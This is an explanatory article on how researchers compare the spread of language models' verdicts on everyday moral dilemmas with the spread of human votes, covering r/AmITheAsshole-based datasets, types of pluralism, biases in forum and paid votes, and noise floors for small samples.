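# How well language models' moral verdicts match the spread of human judgment

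## Comparing a model's verdicts with a divided public

People turn to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for advice on moral questions. Many evaluations of these models' moral verdicts check only whether the model chose the answer that most people chose. Newer research compares how people divide over a dilemma with how a model's answers divide when researchers give it the same dilemma repeatedly. Much of the test material consists of everyday moral dilemmas, which *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* defines as difficult situations in daily life in which the morally appropriate action is uncertain.

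One such dilemma comes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong. A user's brother has got into graduate school and asks for help with the cost. The user can afford to help but has two children, and does not pay. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) use this case in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* to illustrate their comparison of human and model judgments.

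Suppose 100 people vote on it, and 55 find the refusal acceptable while 45 find it wrong. Researchers then put the story to a language model 100 times, each time in a new conversation. A model picks its words partly at random, so its verdict can vary between runs, but this model calls the refusal acceptable in 98 of them. Its usual verdict matches the majority's, but its verdicts are much less divided than the human ones.

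A few terms make the comparison exact:

- The vote share, written p, is the fraction of people who gave a particular verdict on one dilemma. For "acceptable" it is 0.55. The model's share, written q, is 0.98.
- The verdict distribution is the way all the verdicts on one dilemma spread over the possible answers: 55 to 45 for the people, 98 to 2 for the model.
- The consensus level is the share of the more popular human verdict, here 0.55. With two possible answers it runs from 0.5 (an even split) to 1.0 (unanimity).
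- The gap is the distance between p and q, whichever is larger: here 0.43.

The model has directional alignment on this dilemma because its more frequent verdict is the one most people chose. It lacks distributional alignment, which requires a small gap. The direction means little near an even split. If a model called the refusal acceptable in 48 runs out of 100, its more frequent verdict would be the minority's, but the gap would be only 0.07.

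A model is overconfident when its verdicts are more one-sided than the human votes, as in the tuition case. The opposite error occurs where people agree. If 97 of 100 people say it is wrong to steal candy from a toddler, but the model gives that verdict in only 60 of 100 runs, the model is falsely divided. Its gap is 0.37, close to the 0.43 of the tuition case, so an average gap over many dilemmas would not distinguish the two errors. They need different corrections. Pulling every verdict distribution halfway towards an even split would cut the tuition gap from 0.43 to 0.19, but it would open a gap of about 0.24 for a model that had matched the candy votes exactly. The largest gaps occur when a model consistently gives the verdict that nearly everyone rejects.

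Language models fail to match human judgment both when people are divided and when they largely agree. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on requests for advice. When people were split about evenly, a given model recommended the same action in more than 91 percent of its repeated answers, on average. When people largely agreed, some of the most capable models still favoured the opposite action in 15 to 20 percent of cases.

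### Frequency, confidence and prediction

The 98 runs out of 100 measure how often the model gives the same verdict. This number is easy to confuse with the model's stated confidence in its verdict, or with its estimate of how many people would agree. The tuition model might call the refusal acceptable in nearly every run, put its confidence at 70 percent when asked, and estimate that 60 people in 100 would take the same view. These answers are compatible, just as a person can hold a firm opinion, repeat it whenever the subject comes up, and know that half the neighbours disagree.

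In most research on language models, "overconfident" describes stated confidence that exceeds accuracy, which researchers can check only on questions with a known answer. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) gives a human example: people who said they were 100 percent sure of an answer were right 81 percent of the time. Measuring overconfidence on a divided moral question instead involves comparing the model's share with the vote share, so the model need not state any confidence.

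Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, give an example of a model that is well calibrated but fails to predict disagreement. Sixty percent of people give an item one label and 40 percent give it the other, and the model predicts the majority label with 100 percent confidence. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the rate of correct answers, is perfect here because the majority label counts as correct. But as an estimate of the share of people who chose that label, 100 percent is 40 points too high and leaves out everyone who disagreed.

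Ni and colleagues used this distinction to reconcile two results. Developers train some models by rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, which teaches them to reason at length before answering. Other researchers had found that this kind of reasoning improves calibration, but Ni and colleagues found that models trained this way were worse at predicting disagreement on items that split people. Both results can be true because the two tests have different targets. If the target were the vote of one randomly chosen person instead of the majority label, a well-calibrated model would report 60 percent confidence, which matches the vote share.

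Their experiments also show that the result depends on which quantity is measured. They used hate speech, emotions in online posts and the helpfulness of chatbot answers, and obtained a distribution from each model in two ways. The model either stated what proportion of people would choose a label, or named the most likely human label ten times and the researchers counted the answers. On randomly chosen items, the stated proportions were closer to the human votes in 92.5 percent of the paired comparisons, but the repeated answers were usually better at finding the majority label. Both methods asked the model to predict other people's judgments, whereas the 98 runs in the tuition case record the model's own verdicts.

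A model's share near one half is also hard to interpret because varied answers can reflect either real disagreement among people or uncertainty unrelated to human opinion (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*). Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, a collection of community judgments on real-life anecdotes, similarly distinguish intrinsic uncertainty, which is inherent in the divided judgments, from model uncertainty, which comes from the limits of what the model has learned. An even split of answers matches human judgment only on dilemmas that divide people, which the stolen candy case does not.

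### Why people divide

Russo and colleagues illustrate human and model evaluations of the tuition dilemma with reasons that point to more than one source of disagreement. One reason in favour of the refusal is that a parent has a greater obligation to the children, and one against it is that family comes first. Two people who gave these reasons could agree on every fact and still reach different verdicts because they would weigh the obligations differently. Another reason for paying is that the user would be a role model for the children. This reason and the defence of the refusal both concern the children's good, but they rest on different ideas of what that good is. The last printed reason is that the refusal is wrong if the user can pay without putting the children at risk. That verdict depends on the family's finances, which readers know only from the user's own account.

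Missing information of this kind is common enough that the forum has a verdict for it, INFO ("not enough information"). Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) count INFO among five standard verdicts in the preprint of the same study. The two that simply blame or clear the narrator make up 98.6 percent of the verdicts, leaving 1.4 percent for INFO and the other two. Most voters who lack a fact presumably guess at it and vote anyway.

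Researchers who study annotation, the work of having people label texts, have drawn up similar lists. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports one by Sandri and colleagues: sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes instructions too vague to determine an answer from items that contain too little information to determine one, two problems that often share a name. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives an example of missing information: whether a text with a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the text may not reveal. Vague instructions also affect judgments of moral dilemmas. "Was this wrong?" can be read as asking whether the act was permissible or whether the person deserves blame, so two voters who agree on both points may answer differently.

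Some apparent disagreement disappears when annotators review their answers. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of comments labelled for toxicity, annotators went back over their apparent disagreements, corrected errors, and marked cases in which they accepted the differing labels as equally correct. Before this review, they had given identical answers on 34 to 82 percent of comments, depending on the question. Afterwards, the figure was at least 72 percent on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations that the annotators recognised as valid. These percentages are for toxicity labels and do not carry over to verdicts on family quarrels, but they show how far a raw count of differing answers can overstate real disagreement.

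When people nearly all agree, careless answers make them look more divided than they are. If everyone holds the same view of a dilemma but ten voters in 100 click at random, about five will choose the other side, and the vote will be 95 to 5 instead of unanimous. Ni and colleagues require at least two dissenters for each item in their divided set, because a single dissenting vote may be a mistake. People also change their answers over time. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants judged the same sacrificial dilemmas, in which harm to some people would save others, twice within 6 to 8 days. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.66, where 1 would mean a perfect linear match. The differences may reflect both measurement error and real changes of mind. Either way, a few of the 55 who accept the refusal today could join the 45 next week.

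Only part of the spread in people's answers is moral disagreement. Some voters press the wrong button, and two voters who imagine different family finances are judging different cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes a similar explanation for differences between cultures. One society may accept polygamy and another reject it because they live under different conditions, even though both hold the same basic principles. Other disputes are moral but arise from different factual beliefs, as when people disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. Philosophers pay most attention to "radical" disagreements, which would remain even if both sides had all the evidence and neither was biased or reasoned badly. According to the entry, it is too early to estimate the extent of these disagreements with confidence.

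Facts and values are also hard to separate. *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* notes that people's answers to whether the Covid-19 lockdowns were an overreaction may depend on how they rank freedom against public health, even though the question sounds factual. A vote share combines all these sources of disagreement, so a figure of 45% can't show whether the split comes from a clash of values or a misreading.

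The number also does not show who is right. Lourie and colleagues place their work in descriptive ethics, which studies people's moral judgments without prescribing any. A model that matched the tuition votes exactly would reproduce how those 100 people judged, but it would not follow that refusing to pay is 55 percent right. A divided vote also does not prove that the question has no answer. The philosopher John Mackie used the variety of moral codes to argue against the existence of moral facts, but even he acknowledged that this variety does not directly imply that there are none. Taubenfeld and colleagues call their comparison a diagnostic tool and leave open how an assistant should behave when people disagree.

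### Three kinds of pluralism

Matching the votes is one of several ways a model could represent disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three, and each would call for a different response to the tuition dilemma.

A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as members of a chosen population do. Over 100 runs, the model would accept the refusal about 55 times and condemn it about 45 times. Sorensen and colleagues consider this essential when a model stands in for a population, for instance to test a survey before people take it. They also warn that such a model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

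An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question in one response, including those that a significant part of the population would accept. On the tuition dilemma, it would set out both the duty to the children and the brother's claim. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Deciding which answers are reasonable is difficult, and a model that wrongly includes weak ones presents them as equal to strong ones.

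Steerable pluralism means a model faithfully takes up a perspective on request. If asked to judge as someone who puts loyalty to siblings first, the model would reason from that value and probably condemn the refusal. Somebody must decide which perspectives to allow, and a perspective that is too broad can lead to stereotypes.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. If all 100 replies explained both sides but 98 then accepted the refusal, the model would do well on Overton pluralism and badly on distributional pluralism. Lake and colleagues (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that training a raw language model to be an assistant moves it in this direction, so that a single longer response combines information that the raw model spread over many. Counting verdicts does not reveal this change. Taubenfeld and colleagues, for example, instruct their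 models to commit to one course of action, as a user who insists on a clear recommendation might.

Distributional pluralism also requires specifying a population, and the choice of population can determine the result. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second prefer option A. A model that reverses these figures is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group. When the groups are combined, the actual and predicted shares are both 50 percent, so the gap is zero.

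## Moral datasets that keep every vote

To compare verdict distributions, researchers need a dataset that records how many people gave each verdict on each dilemma. They mainly collect these votes by counting verdicts in forum threads, especially on r/AmITheAsshole (AITA), or by paying people to judge dilemmas online. Scruples, the collection by Lourie and colleagues, contains one dataset of each kind.

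### From a forum thread to a vote share

The larger dataset, the Anecdotes, consists of 32,766 stories that users posted on AITA between November 2018 and April 2019. In one of them, the narrator tells a door-to-door salesperson "not interested" and closes the door before he can speak. All seven voters sided with the narrator.

AITA has no ballot. Users vote by writing an abbreviation such as NTA ("not the asshole") in a comment, and Lourie and colleagues wrote rules to turn the comments into counts:

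1. Discard deleted comments, comments by moderators and very short comments.
2. Keep only top-level comments, which reply directly to the story. Comments further down often respond to another commenter.
3. Search each comment for one of the abbreviations, or for the phrase behind it, such as "everyone sucks here", allowing for a small typing error.
4. If a comment contains two verdicts, take the first, unless a word such as "but" or "however" between them signals a change of attitude.
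5. Add up the votes for each verdict.

Narrators sometimes edit their posts in response to the comments, so Lourie and colleagues used the original version, which a bot preserves in the thread, and dropped stories whose original they could not find.

In the development set, a sample of 2,500 stories, the votes divide over five verdicts:

- The other party is in the wrong (NTA): 54.4 percent
- The narrator is in the wrong (YTA): 29.8 percent
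- Nobody is in the wrong (NAH): 8.9 percent
- Everybody is in the wrong (ESH): 4.8 percent
- More information needed (INFO): 2.1 percent

To check the rules, Lourie and colleagues labelled 625 posts and 625 comments by hand. The rules extracted verdicts with an average F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines precision (the fraction of votes counted for a verdict that belong there) with recall (the fraction of a verdict's votes that the rules find). Recall was 0.94 for votes against the other party but only 0.86 for "nobody" and 0.78 for "more information", so the counts slightly understate the two verdicts that blame no one. Correcting for precision and recall would change each of the five frequencies by at most two percentage points. The figure for "more information" is the least certain because the sample contains only about ten such votes.

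Popular stories attract most of the 626,714 votes. The mean is 19 votes per story but the median is eight, and some stories have thousands more votes than others. On a story with eight votes, one vote changes the vote share by 12.5 percentage points.

The vote share also depends on how researchers group the verdicts. In another of the Anecdotes, a stranger messages the narrator to ask for sex, and the narrator agrees to meet but sends him the address of a Holocaust museum. Of 62 voters, 38 blamed the stranger, 17 blamed the narrator, 5 blamed both and 2 wanted more information. If all five verdicts count, 27 percent blamed the narrator alone. Russo and colleagues keep only NTA and YTA votes, which would raise the figure to 31 percent. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) drops INFO votes and counts votes that blame both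 as votes against the narrator, which would give 37 percent.

Other papers filter the forum differently. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) excludes stories with fewer than 50 comments, which leaves 1,260,818 votes on 7,500 stories, an average of 168 per story. *Morality in the mundane* (2023), which draws on 351,067 posts and 10.3 million top-level comments, reverses a verdict that follows a negation, as in "I do not think YTA". *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2022) leaves out every comment with a score (upvotes minus downvotes) below 3. That rule removes jokes and spam, but it probably also removes unpopular verdicts, which makes the remaining votes look more unanimous.

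### Paid comparisons of two actions

For the second part of Scruples, the Dilemmas, Lourie and colleagues reduced the titles of the Anecdotes to short descriptions of actions and paired these descriptions at random. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which action in each pair was less ethical. For one pair, all five workers thought that telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library was worse than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

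Five workers judged each of the about 10,000 pairs, and another five judged the pairs in the development and test sets, which researchers use to tune and score models. With five votes, the consensus level can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, so an even split cannot occur.

A vote on one of these pairs ranks two actions but does not show whether the worker considered either wrong. Random pairing also produces odd comparisons. In one pair, three workers objected more to making a roommate pay to eat shared food, and two objected more to being hurt that a friend had an abortion. Lourie and colleagues suspect that such pairs are hard to judge because the actions come from unrelated contexts and often neither is clearly worse. A 3–2 split may therefore reflect the awkward pairing more than moral disagreement.

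### What a single label leaves out

Each item in Scruples also has a conventional label, the answer with the most votes. In one story, the narrator considers having a car towed after its driver ignored a warning not to park there. Fourteen people sided with the narrator, nobody voted against, and one asked for more information. In another, the narrator keeps quiet about a friend who is cheating on his wife, and the vote was 8 to 7 in the narrator's favour. Both stories have the same label, so a model that sides with the narrator in every run is scored as correct on both, even though it matches the vote share only on the first. If one of the eight had voted the other way, the label on the second story would have flipped. Lourie and colleagues also found that models usually predicted the vote distribution better when trained on the votes than on the majority labels.

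AITA's own verdict is also a single label. After 18 hours, a bot gives the post the verdict of the top-scoring comment, according to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022). One popular comment can decide the label even if most commenters disagree with it. In the data for *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, about 75 percent of post labels clear the narrator, compared with about 66 percent of comments.

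Several well-known moral datasets have no vote shares. ETHICS, a benchmark by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, labels everyday scenarios as wrong or not wrong, and its creators chose cases with a clear answer. Social Chemistry 101 pairs social situations with "rules of thumb", short norms that annotators wrote. Some of the situations come from AITA, however, and *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) matches them with the verdicts of individual forum users.

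*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced MoralChoice, a set of scenarios for surveying language models. Each scenario offers two actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly preferable, as when a driver can wait for a pedestrian or run them over. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, neither is, as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to die. Comparing the two groups can show whether a model is less certain on harder questions, but not whether it is uncertain to the right degree, because a dilemma that divides people 50 to 50 and one that divides them 70 to 30 could both count as highly ambiguous.

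The human annotators for MoralChoice answered a different question, which was whether each action breaks moral rules such as "do not kill", from a list by the philosopher Bernard Gert. People can agree that helping the mother die breaks this rule and still disagree about whether to do it. Annotators also sometimes disagreed about whether an action broke a rule. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses only the high-ambiguity scenarios in which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the rule in question.

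Annotations of dilemmas from DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday quandaries by Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2025), show how much disagreement can be lost when each dilemma gets a single label. For *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) adapted 100 of the dilemmas and had three annotators choose between two options, first from the dilemma alone and then after reading each option's negative consequences. Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.32 for the first choice and 0.36 for the second.

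Any two annotators chose the same option in 65 to 69 percent of the dilemmas. With three voters and two options, that means about half the dilemmas split two to one. Shafiei and colleagues resolved these splits by majority vote. Careless answering is unlikely to explain the low agreement, because the same annotators reached a kappa of 0.92 on which option was better for the person described. Uncertainty about the consequences explains little of it, since agreement barely rose once annotators had read them. But three votes per dilemma are too few to show whether the public is evenly divided or has only a small dissenting minority.

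### Datasets from 2025 and 2026

Several recent datasets keep the full vote. The Moral Dilemma Dataset, by Russo and colleagues, has 51,776 judgments on 1,618 AITA stories. STAR, a set of advice requests by Taubenfeld and colleagues, has ten votes from paid participants on each of its 2,262 scenarios. MoralMoments, by Chen and colleagues, covers only 135 AITA stories but averages 406 votes on each. It also includes estimates of how certain each side sounded, made by a language model that classified the voters' comments. The majority usually sounded more certain when the minority was smaller than about 30 percent, but near an even split, either side could sound more certain.

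Researchers have also collected newer AITA threads because models are less likely to have been trained on them. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 posts from January to March 2025. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses the 1,000 posts that divided commenters most, out of 3,272 from the same months. MoralMoments also consists mostly of divided stories. In 105 of its 135 stories, the minority verdict has between 30 and 50 percent of the votes. A model whose gap from human judgment is largest on divided dilemmas will have a larger average gap on these two datasets than on ordinary AITA posts, so average gaps from different datasets are not directly comparable.

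Psychology experiments also provide vote shares. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses 20 dilemmas from an earlier study that had published the rate at which people chose each option. The researchers rewrote one dilemma so that the main character had to act instead of letting something happen, and they gave no human rate for it because the published rate was for a different story. Vote shares from forums likewise apply only to the text that the voters read.

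Most of these votes come from English-language sources. One exception is a survey for *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024), in which 30 Chinese university students chose between two options in scenarios about moral concepts. Thirty votes are more than most of the Anecdotes have, but university students are a narrow sample of a country's population.

The table compares the datasets for which researchers collected several human votes per item. Averages are total votes divided by items.

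| Source | Items | Votes per item | Answer options | Who voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scruples Anecdotes (Lourie and colleagues) | 32,766 AITA stories | Median 8, average 19 | Narrator, other party, everybody or nobody in the wrong; more information needed | AITA commenters, 2018–2019 |
| Scruples Dilemmas (Lourie and colleagues) | About 10,000 pairs of actions | 5; 10 in the development and test sets | Which action is less ethical | Mechanical Turk workers, many in the US |
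| *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* | 7,500 AITA stories | Average 168 | The four AITA verdicts other than INFO | AITA commenters |
| Moral Dilemma Dataset (Russo and colleagues) | 1,618 AITA stories | Average 32 | Acceptable or unacceptable | AITA commenters, from July 2024 |
| MoralMoments (Chen and colleagues) | 135 AITA stories | At least 50, average 406 | Narrator at fault or not | AITA commenters, up to 2020 |
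| STAR (Taubenfeld and colleagues) | 2,262 requests for advice | 10 | Two actions | 550 raters, mostly from the US and UK |
| DailyDilemmas, adapted (Shafiei and colleagues) | 100 everyday dilemmas | 3 | Two actions | Three annotators |
| *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* | Scenarios built on moral words | 30 | Two options | Chinese university students |

### What a forum vote measures

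Statistical methods often treat the votes on a story as independent draws from one population. BEST, which Lourie and colleagues use to estimate the highest score any model could reach, also assumes that the number of votes on a story is unrelated to the verdict. AITA votes fit these assumptions only loosely.

Forum users choose which stories to answer. Chen and colleagues started from 102,998 AITA posts, but only 9,998 had at least 50 top-level comments with a usable verdict. A dataset with that threshold covers only the tenth of stories that drew the most comments. According to *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, posts whose authors the forum clears typically score higher than posts whose authors it blames. Reddit shows high-scoring posts to more people, so stories with a sympathetic narrator probably reach more voters. The datasets don't record readers who didn't vote, so nobody can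 tell how their verdicts would have changed the result.

Earlier votes can also influence later ones. AITA's reply form appears above the comments, so users can vote without reading what others wrote, but they can also scroll down first. Chen and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 2,159 paid participants to test the effect of seeing other people's votes. Each participant judged two stories from MoralMoments and rated their confidence. Some then saw what percentage of forum commenters agreed and disagreed with them, while a control group did a task about the stories' topics. Everyone then judged each story again.

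Participants switched verdict or became less confident in 5.3 percent of judgments in the control group and 15.9 percent in the group that saw the vote. Among those who saw the vote, the figure was 27.3 percent when they learned that they were in the minority and 7.9 percent when they were in the majority. Seeing the vote also made some participants more confident in their verdict, more often those in the majority.

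These rates give a rough idea of how far herding could distort a vote. Suppose independent voters would split 60 to 40 on a story. If everyone saw that result once, and every weakened judgment were a switched verdict, the split would become about 66 to 34. The real effect of seeing it once should be smaller, because some people lose confidence without switching. But forum users see arguments and upvotes as well as verdicts, and each new vote can influence the next. The experiment did not test those conditions. Forum votes therefore probably overstate consensus by an unknown amount, which would make an overconfident model's gap look smaller than it is.

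Upvotes seem more vulnerable to herding than comments. Chen and colleagues chose not to use upvotes partly because they tend to concentrate on the majority or official verdict, a pattern the researchers attribute to social cascades.

Little is known about AITA's voters except that they use English, which most of the world's population does not speak. Russo and colleagues found stated ages and genders for only a limited subset of commenters, and estimated the rest from the other Reddit forums where those people had commented. Without reliable data on the voters, researchers cannot reweight the votes to match a national population, as pollsters do. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another.

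Voters also hear only one side. In the towing story, readers know about the warning from the narrator, and the driver might describe that conversation differently. In the Anecdotes development set, 63.3 percent of votes place no blame on the narrator. This may be partly because narrators tell their stories in their own favour, but people may also post mainly when they feel mistreated. The vote counts do not show how much each explanation contributes.

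A one-sided story is a smaller problem when comparing models with people, as long as both judge the same text. But someone who votes after the narrator has edited the post reads a version that Scruples does not contain. The split in votes then partly reflects facts missing from the model's input.

### What a paid vote measures

Paid studies avoid some of these problems. Researchers choose who judges each dilemma and can hide other people's answers. They can also screen out inattentive participants. Chen and colleagues, for example, required participants to pass at least two of three attention checks, and only 12 of the 2,171 people who finished failed to do so.

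Screening workers can also remove sincere dissent. Lourie and colleagues vetted the workers for the Dilemmas with MACE, a statistical method that estimates a worker's reliability from agreement with other workers. Someone who often disagrees with the others is probably careless if the question is factual, but may hold an unusual view if it is moral. Excluding people with unusual views would make the public look more united than it is.

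Paid annotators also come from a limited range of places. Many of those who judged the Scruples Dilemmas lived in the United States, and most of STAR's 550 raters came from the United States or the United Kingdom. Taubenfeld and colleagues found consistent results across the age, gender and nationality groups they could observe. This offers some reassurance about differences within their pool, but provides little evidence about countries that were barely represented.

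It is also unclear how much of the variation in paid votes reflects stable moral differences. Lourie and colleagues gave 20 of their pairs to 1,000 additional workers and tested whether a few underlying traits, such as a tendency to put loyalty before fairness, could explain who chose which action. The traits explained little of the variation. Workers may weigh each case differently, or they may answer inconsistently when the two actions have nothing in common.

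In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, paid participants gave their first verdict before seeing any votes, so their verdicts can be roughly compared with those of forum voters on the same stories. The share of judgments that weakened was 27.3 percent in the minority, 7.9 percent in the majority and 15.9 percent overall, which implies that about 41 percent of first verdicts went against the forum's majority. If participants had divided as the forum did, around a third would have gone against it, assuming that the stories were spread evenly within the two ranges of disagreement from which Chen and colleagues drew them. Herding on the forum could explain the difference, but so could a different mix of people or hasty first answers from paid participants.

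## How far a few annotators can reveal disagreement

The share of votes for a verdict on a dilemma estimates the true share, which is the fraction of people who would give that verdict if everyone in the voters' population judged the dilemma. A model that matched the true share exactly would still differ from the recorded vote share on most dilemmas, and on average the difference would be larger where fewer people had voted. Researchers therefore need to know how large a gap chance alone produces before they attribute a gap to the model.

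### The gap that chance produces

Suppose exactly half of a population finds an act acceptable, and ten people chosen at random vote on it. The table gives the chance of each split, counting opposite splits such as 6–4 and 4–6 together, and how far the observed share is from the true share of 0.5.

| Observed split | Chance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 252 in 1,024 (25%) | 0 |
| 6–4 | 420 in 1,024 (41%) | 0.1 |
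| 7–3 | 240 in 1,024 (23%) | 0.2 |
| 8–2 | 90 in 1,024 (9%) | 0.3 |
| 9–1 | 20 in 1,024 (2%) | 0.4 |
| 10–0 | 2 in 1,024 (0.2%) | 0.5 |

Multiplying each error by its chance and adding the results gives 126/1,024, or about 0.12. A perfect prediction has an average gap of 0.12 on an evenly divided dilemma with ten votes, the number per scenario in STAR. With 32 votes, the average in the Moral Dilemma Dataset, the same calculation gives 0.07. These figures, like the others in this part, come from arithmetic that assumes people vote independently.

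When the population is evenly split, the expected error in the estimated share is roughly 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. The error is smaller when people mostly agree. If 90 percent of the population shares a view, an estimate from ten votes is off by about 0.07 on average.

Researchers usually estimate the model's share from repeated runs, which adds a second sampling error. Suppose a model and a population are both evenly divided. With ten human votes and 20 model runs, the gap between the two observed shares has a standard deviation of √(0.25/10 + 0.25/20), or 0.19. The average size of the gap is about 0.8 times that, or 0.15, even though the two underlying distributions are identical. With 32 votes and 32 runs, the average is 0.10.

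Even a perfect model would thus be expected to show some gap. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) compares each model's score with a noise floor, the expected score of a perfect simulator given the number of people in the group. Without this adjustment, small demographic groups look harder to simulate than large ones. One way to estimate the floor is to split the human respondents into random halves and compare them. Two halves of 20 from an evenly divided population differ by about 0.125 on average. Researchers must halve this difference to get the floor for the full group, because it is twice the expected error of a perfect prediction for all 40 people.

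Chance can account for many small gaps, but it does little to inflate the large gap of a very one-sided model, so subtracting the floor from every gap would correct too much where the true gap is large. If a model gives one verdict in 98 percent of runs on a dilemma that divides people evenly, the true gap is 0.48. Ten votes overshoot the true share about as often as they undershoot it, and almost every error that widens the gap has a counterpart that narrows it. The expected gap therefore stays at 0.48, and subtracting 0.12 would make the model look better than it is. *DefaultShift* (2026), which compares the output of image generators, subtracts a floor of this kind but describes the result as less biased, not unbiased. As a check on its main claims, it finds the direction of each difference in one half of the sample and measures its size in the other.

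### Why small samples look too united

Ten votes also tend to understate how much people disagree. One measure of disagreement is the variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. Twice the variance is the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree. Calculating the variance from the observed share of n votes amounts to estimating this chance by drawing a ballot, putting it back and drawing again. The same ballot comes up twice with probability 1/n, and a ballot always agrees with itself, so the result is on average only (n − 1)/n of the true variance. For ten voters drawn at random from an evenly divided population, that is 0.225 instead of 0.25. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) removes the bias.

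The consensus level is biased upwards because it is the share of votes for whichever verdict gets more of them. If the true split is even, sampling error in either direction raises it above 0.5. With ten voters, the sample share differs from the true share by 0.12 on average, so the average consensus is 0.62, which wrongly suggests that the public leans moderately to one side. The table shows both figures for different numbers of votes on an evenly divided dilemma.

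| Votes | Average error of the share | Average observed consensus | Observed variance as a fraction of the true variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

Sampling error has the opposite effect on comparisons between groups or between dilemmas, making their averages look more different than they are. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares four models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. The models' estimates varied between societies only 43 to 49 percent as much as the survey averages did. Correcting the survey for sampling noise raised this to 47 to 54 percent, so noise explained only a small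 part of the gap.

Researchers who sort dilemmas by observed consensus, to see whether a model errs where people are divided or where they agree, will put some dilemmas in the wrong group. Out of 1,000 evenly divided dilemmas with ten votes each, about 109 will show a split of 8–2 or wider and be counted as agreement. A perfect model would still predict an even split on those dilemmas, so it would differ from the votes by 0.32 on average and seem to predict division where people agree. Conversely, about one in ten dilemmas with a true split of 70–30 will come out 5–5, and the perfect model's share of 0.7 will look overconfident.

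Sorting by consensus can therefore make a model seem to commit both errors when it commits neither. To avoid this, researchers can sort the dilemmas by one random half of the votes and compare the model with the other half. Chance errors in the second half are independent of the sorting, but using fewer votes raises the floor.

### Estimating the best possible score

A noise ceiling is the best score that any predictor could expect on a given set of votes. For measures on which lower is better, such as the gap, it is a floor. BEST, the method that Lourie and colleagues introduced with Scruples, estimates it by working out how an oracle would score. The oracle knows the true shares on every dilemma but not which people happened to vote. The method has four steps:

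1. Treat the votes on a dilemma as independent draws. Given the true shares, the counts then follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the arithmetic of coin tosses to more than two outcomes.
2. Describe how the true shares vary across the dataset with a Dirichlet distribution, the prior. It has one parameter for each verdict, which behaves like a number of votes already in the box before anyone has voted. The method chooses the parameters that make the dataset's actual counts most probable.
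3. For each dilemma, add the real votes to these parameters. The result, the posterior, is another Dirichlet distribution, which shows how plausible each possible set of true shares is after the vote.
4. Draw a set of true shares from the posterior, score it as the oracle's prediction against the real votes, and repeat. The average over 2,000 to 10,000 rounds is the BEST score.

The procedure works with most measures of fit. Lourie and colleagues mainly use cross-entropy, which averages −ln(q) over the votes, where q is the probability the predictor gave to the verdict each voter chose. Lower scores are better. A predictor that gives every verdict the same probability scores 0.693 when there are two possible verdicts and 1.609 when there are five.

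Suppose four people call an act acceptable and one calls it wrong. A uniform prior, which treats every true share as equally likely in advance, has both parameters equal to 1. The votes raise them to 5 and 2. Under this posterior, the expected value of −ln(p) is 1/5 + 1/6, or 0.367, for "acceptable" and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6, or 1.45, for "wrong". Weighted by the votes, the oracle's expected cross-entropy is 0.8 × 0.367 + 0.2 × 1.45, or about 0.58.

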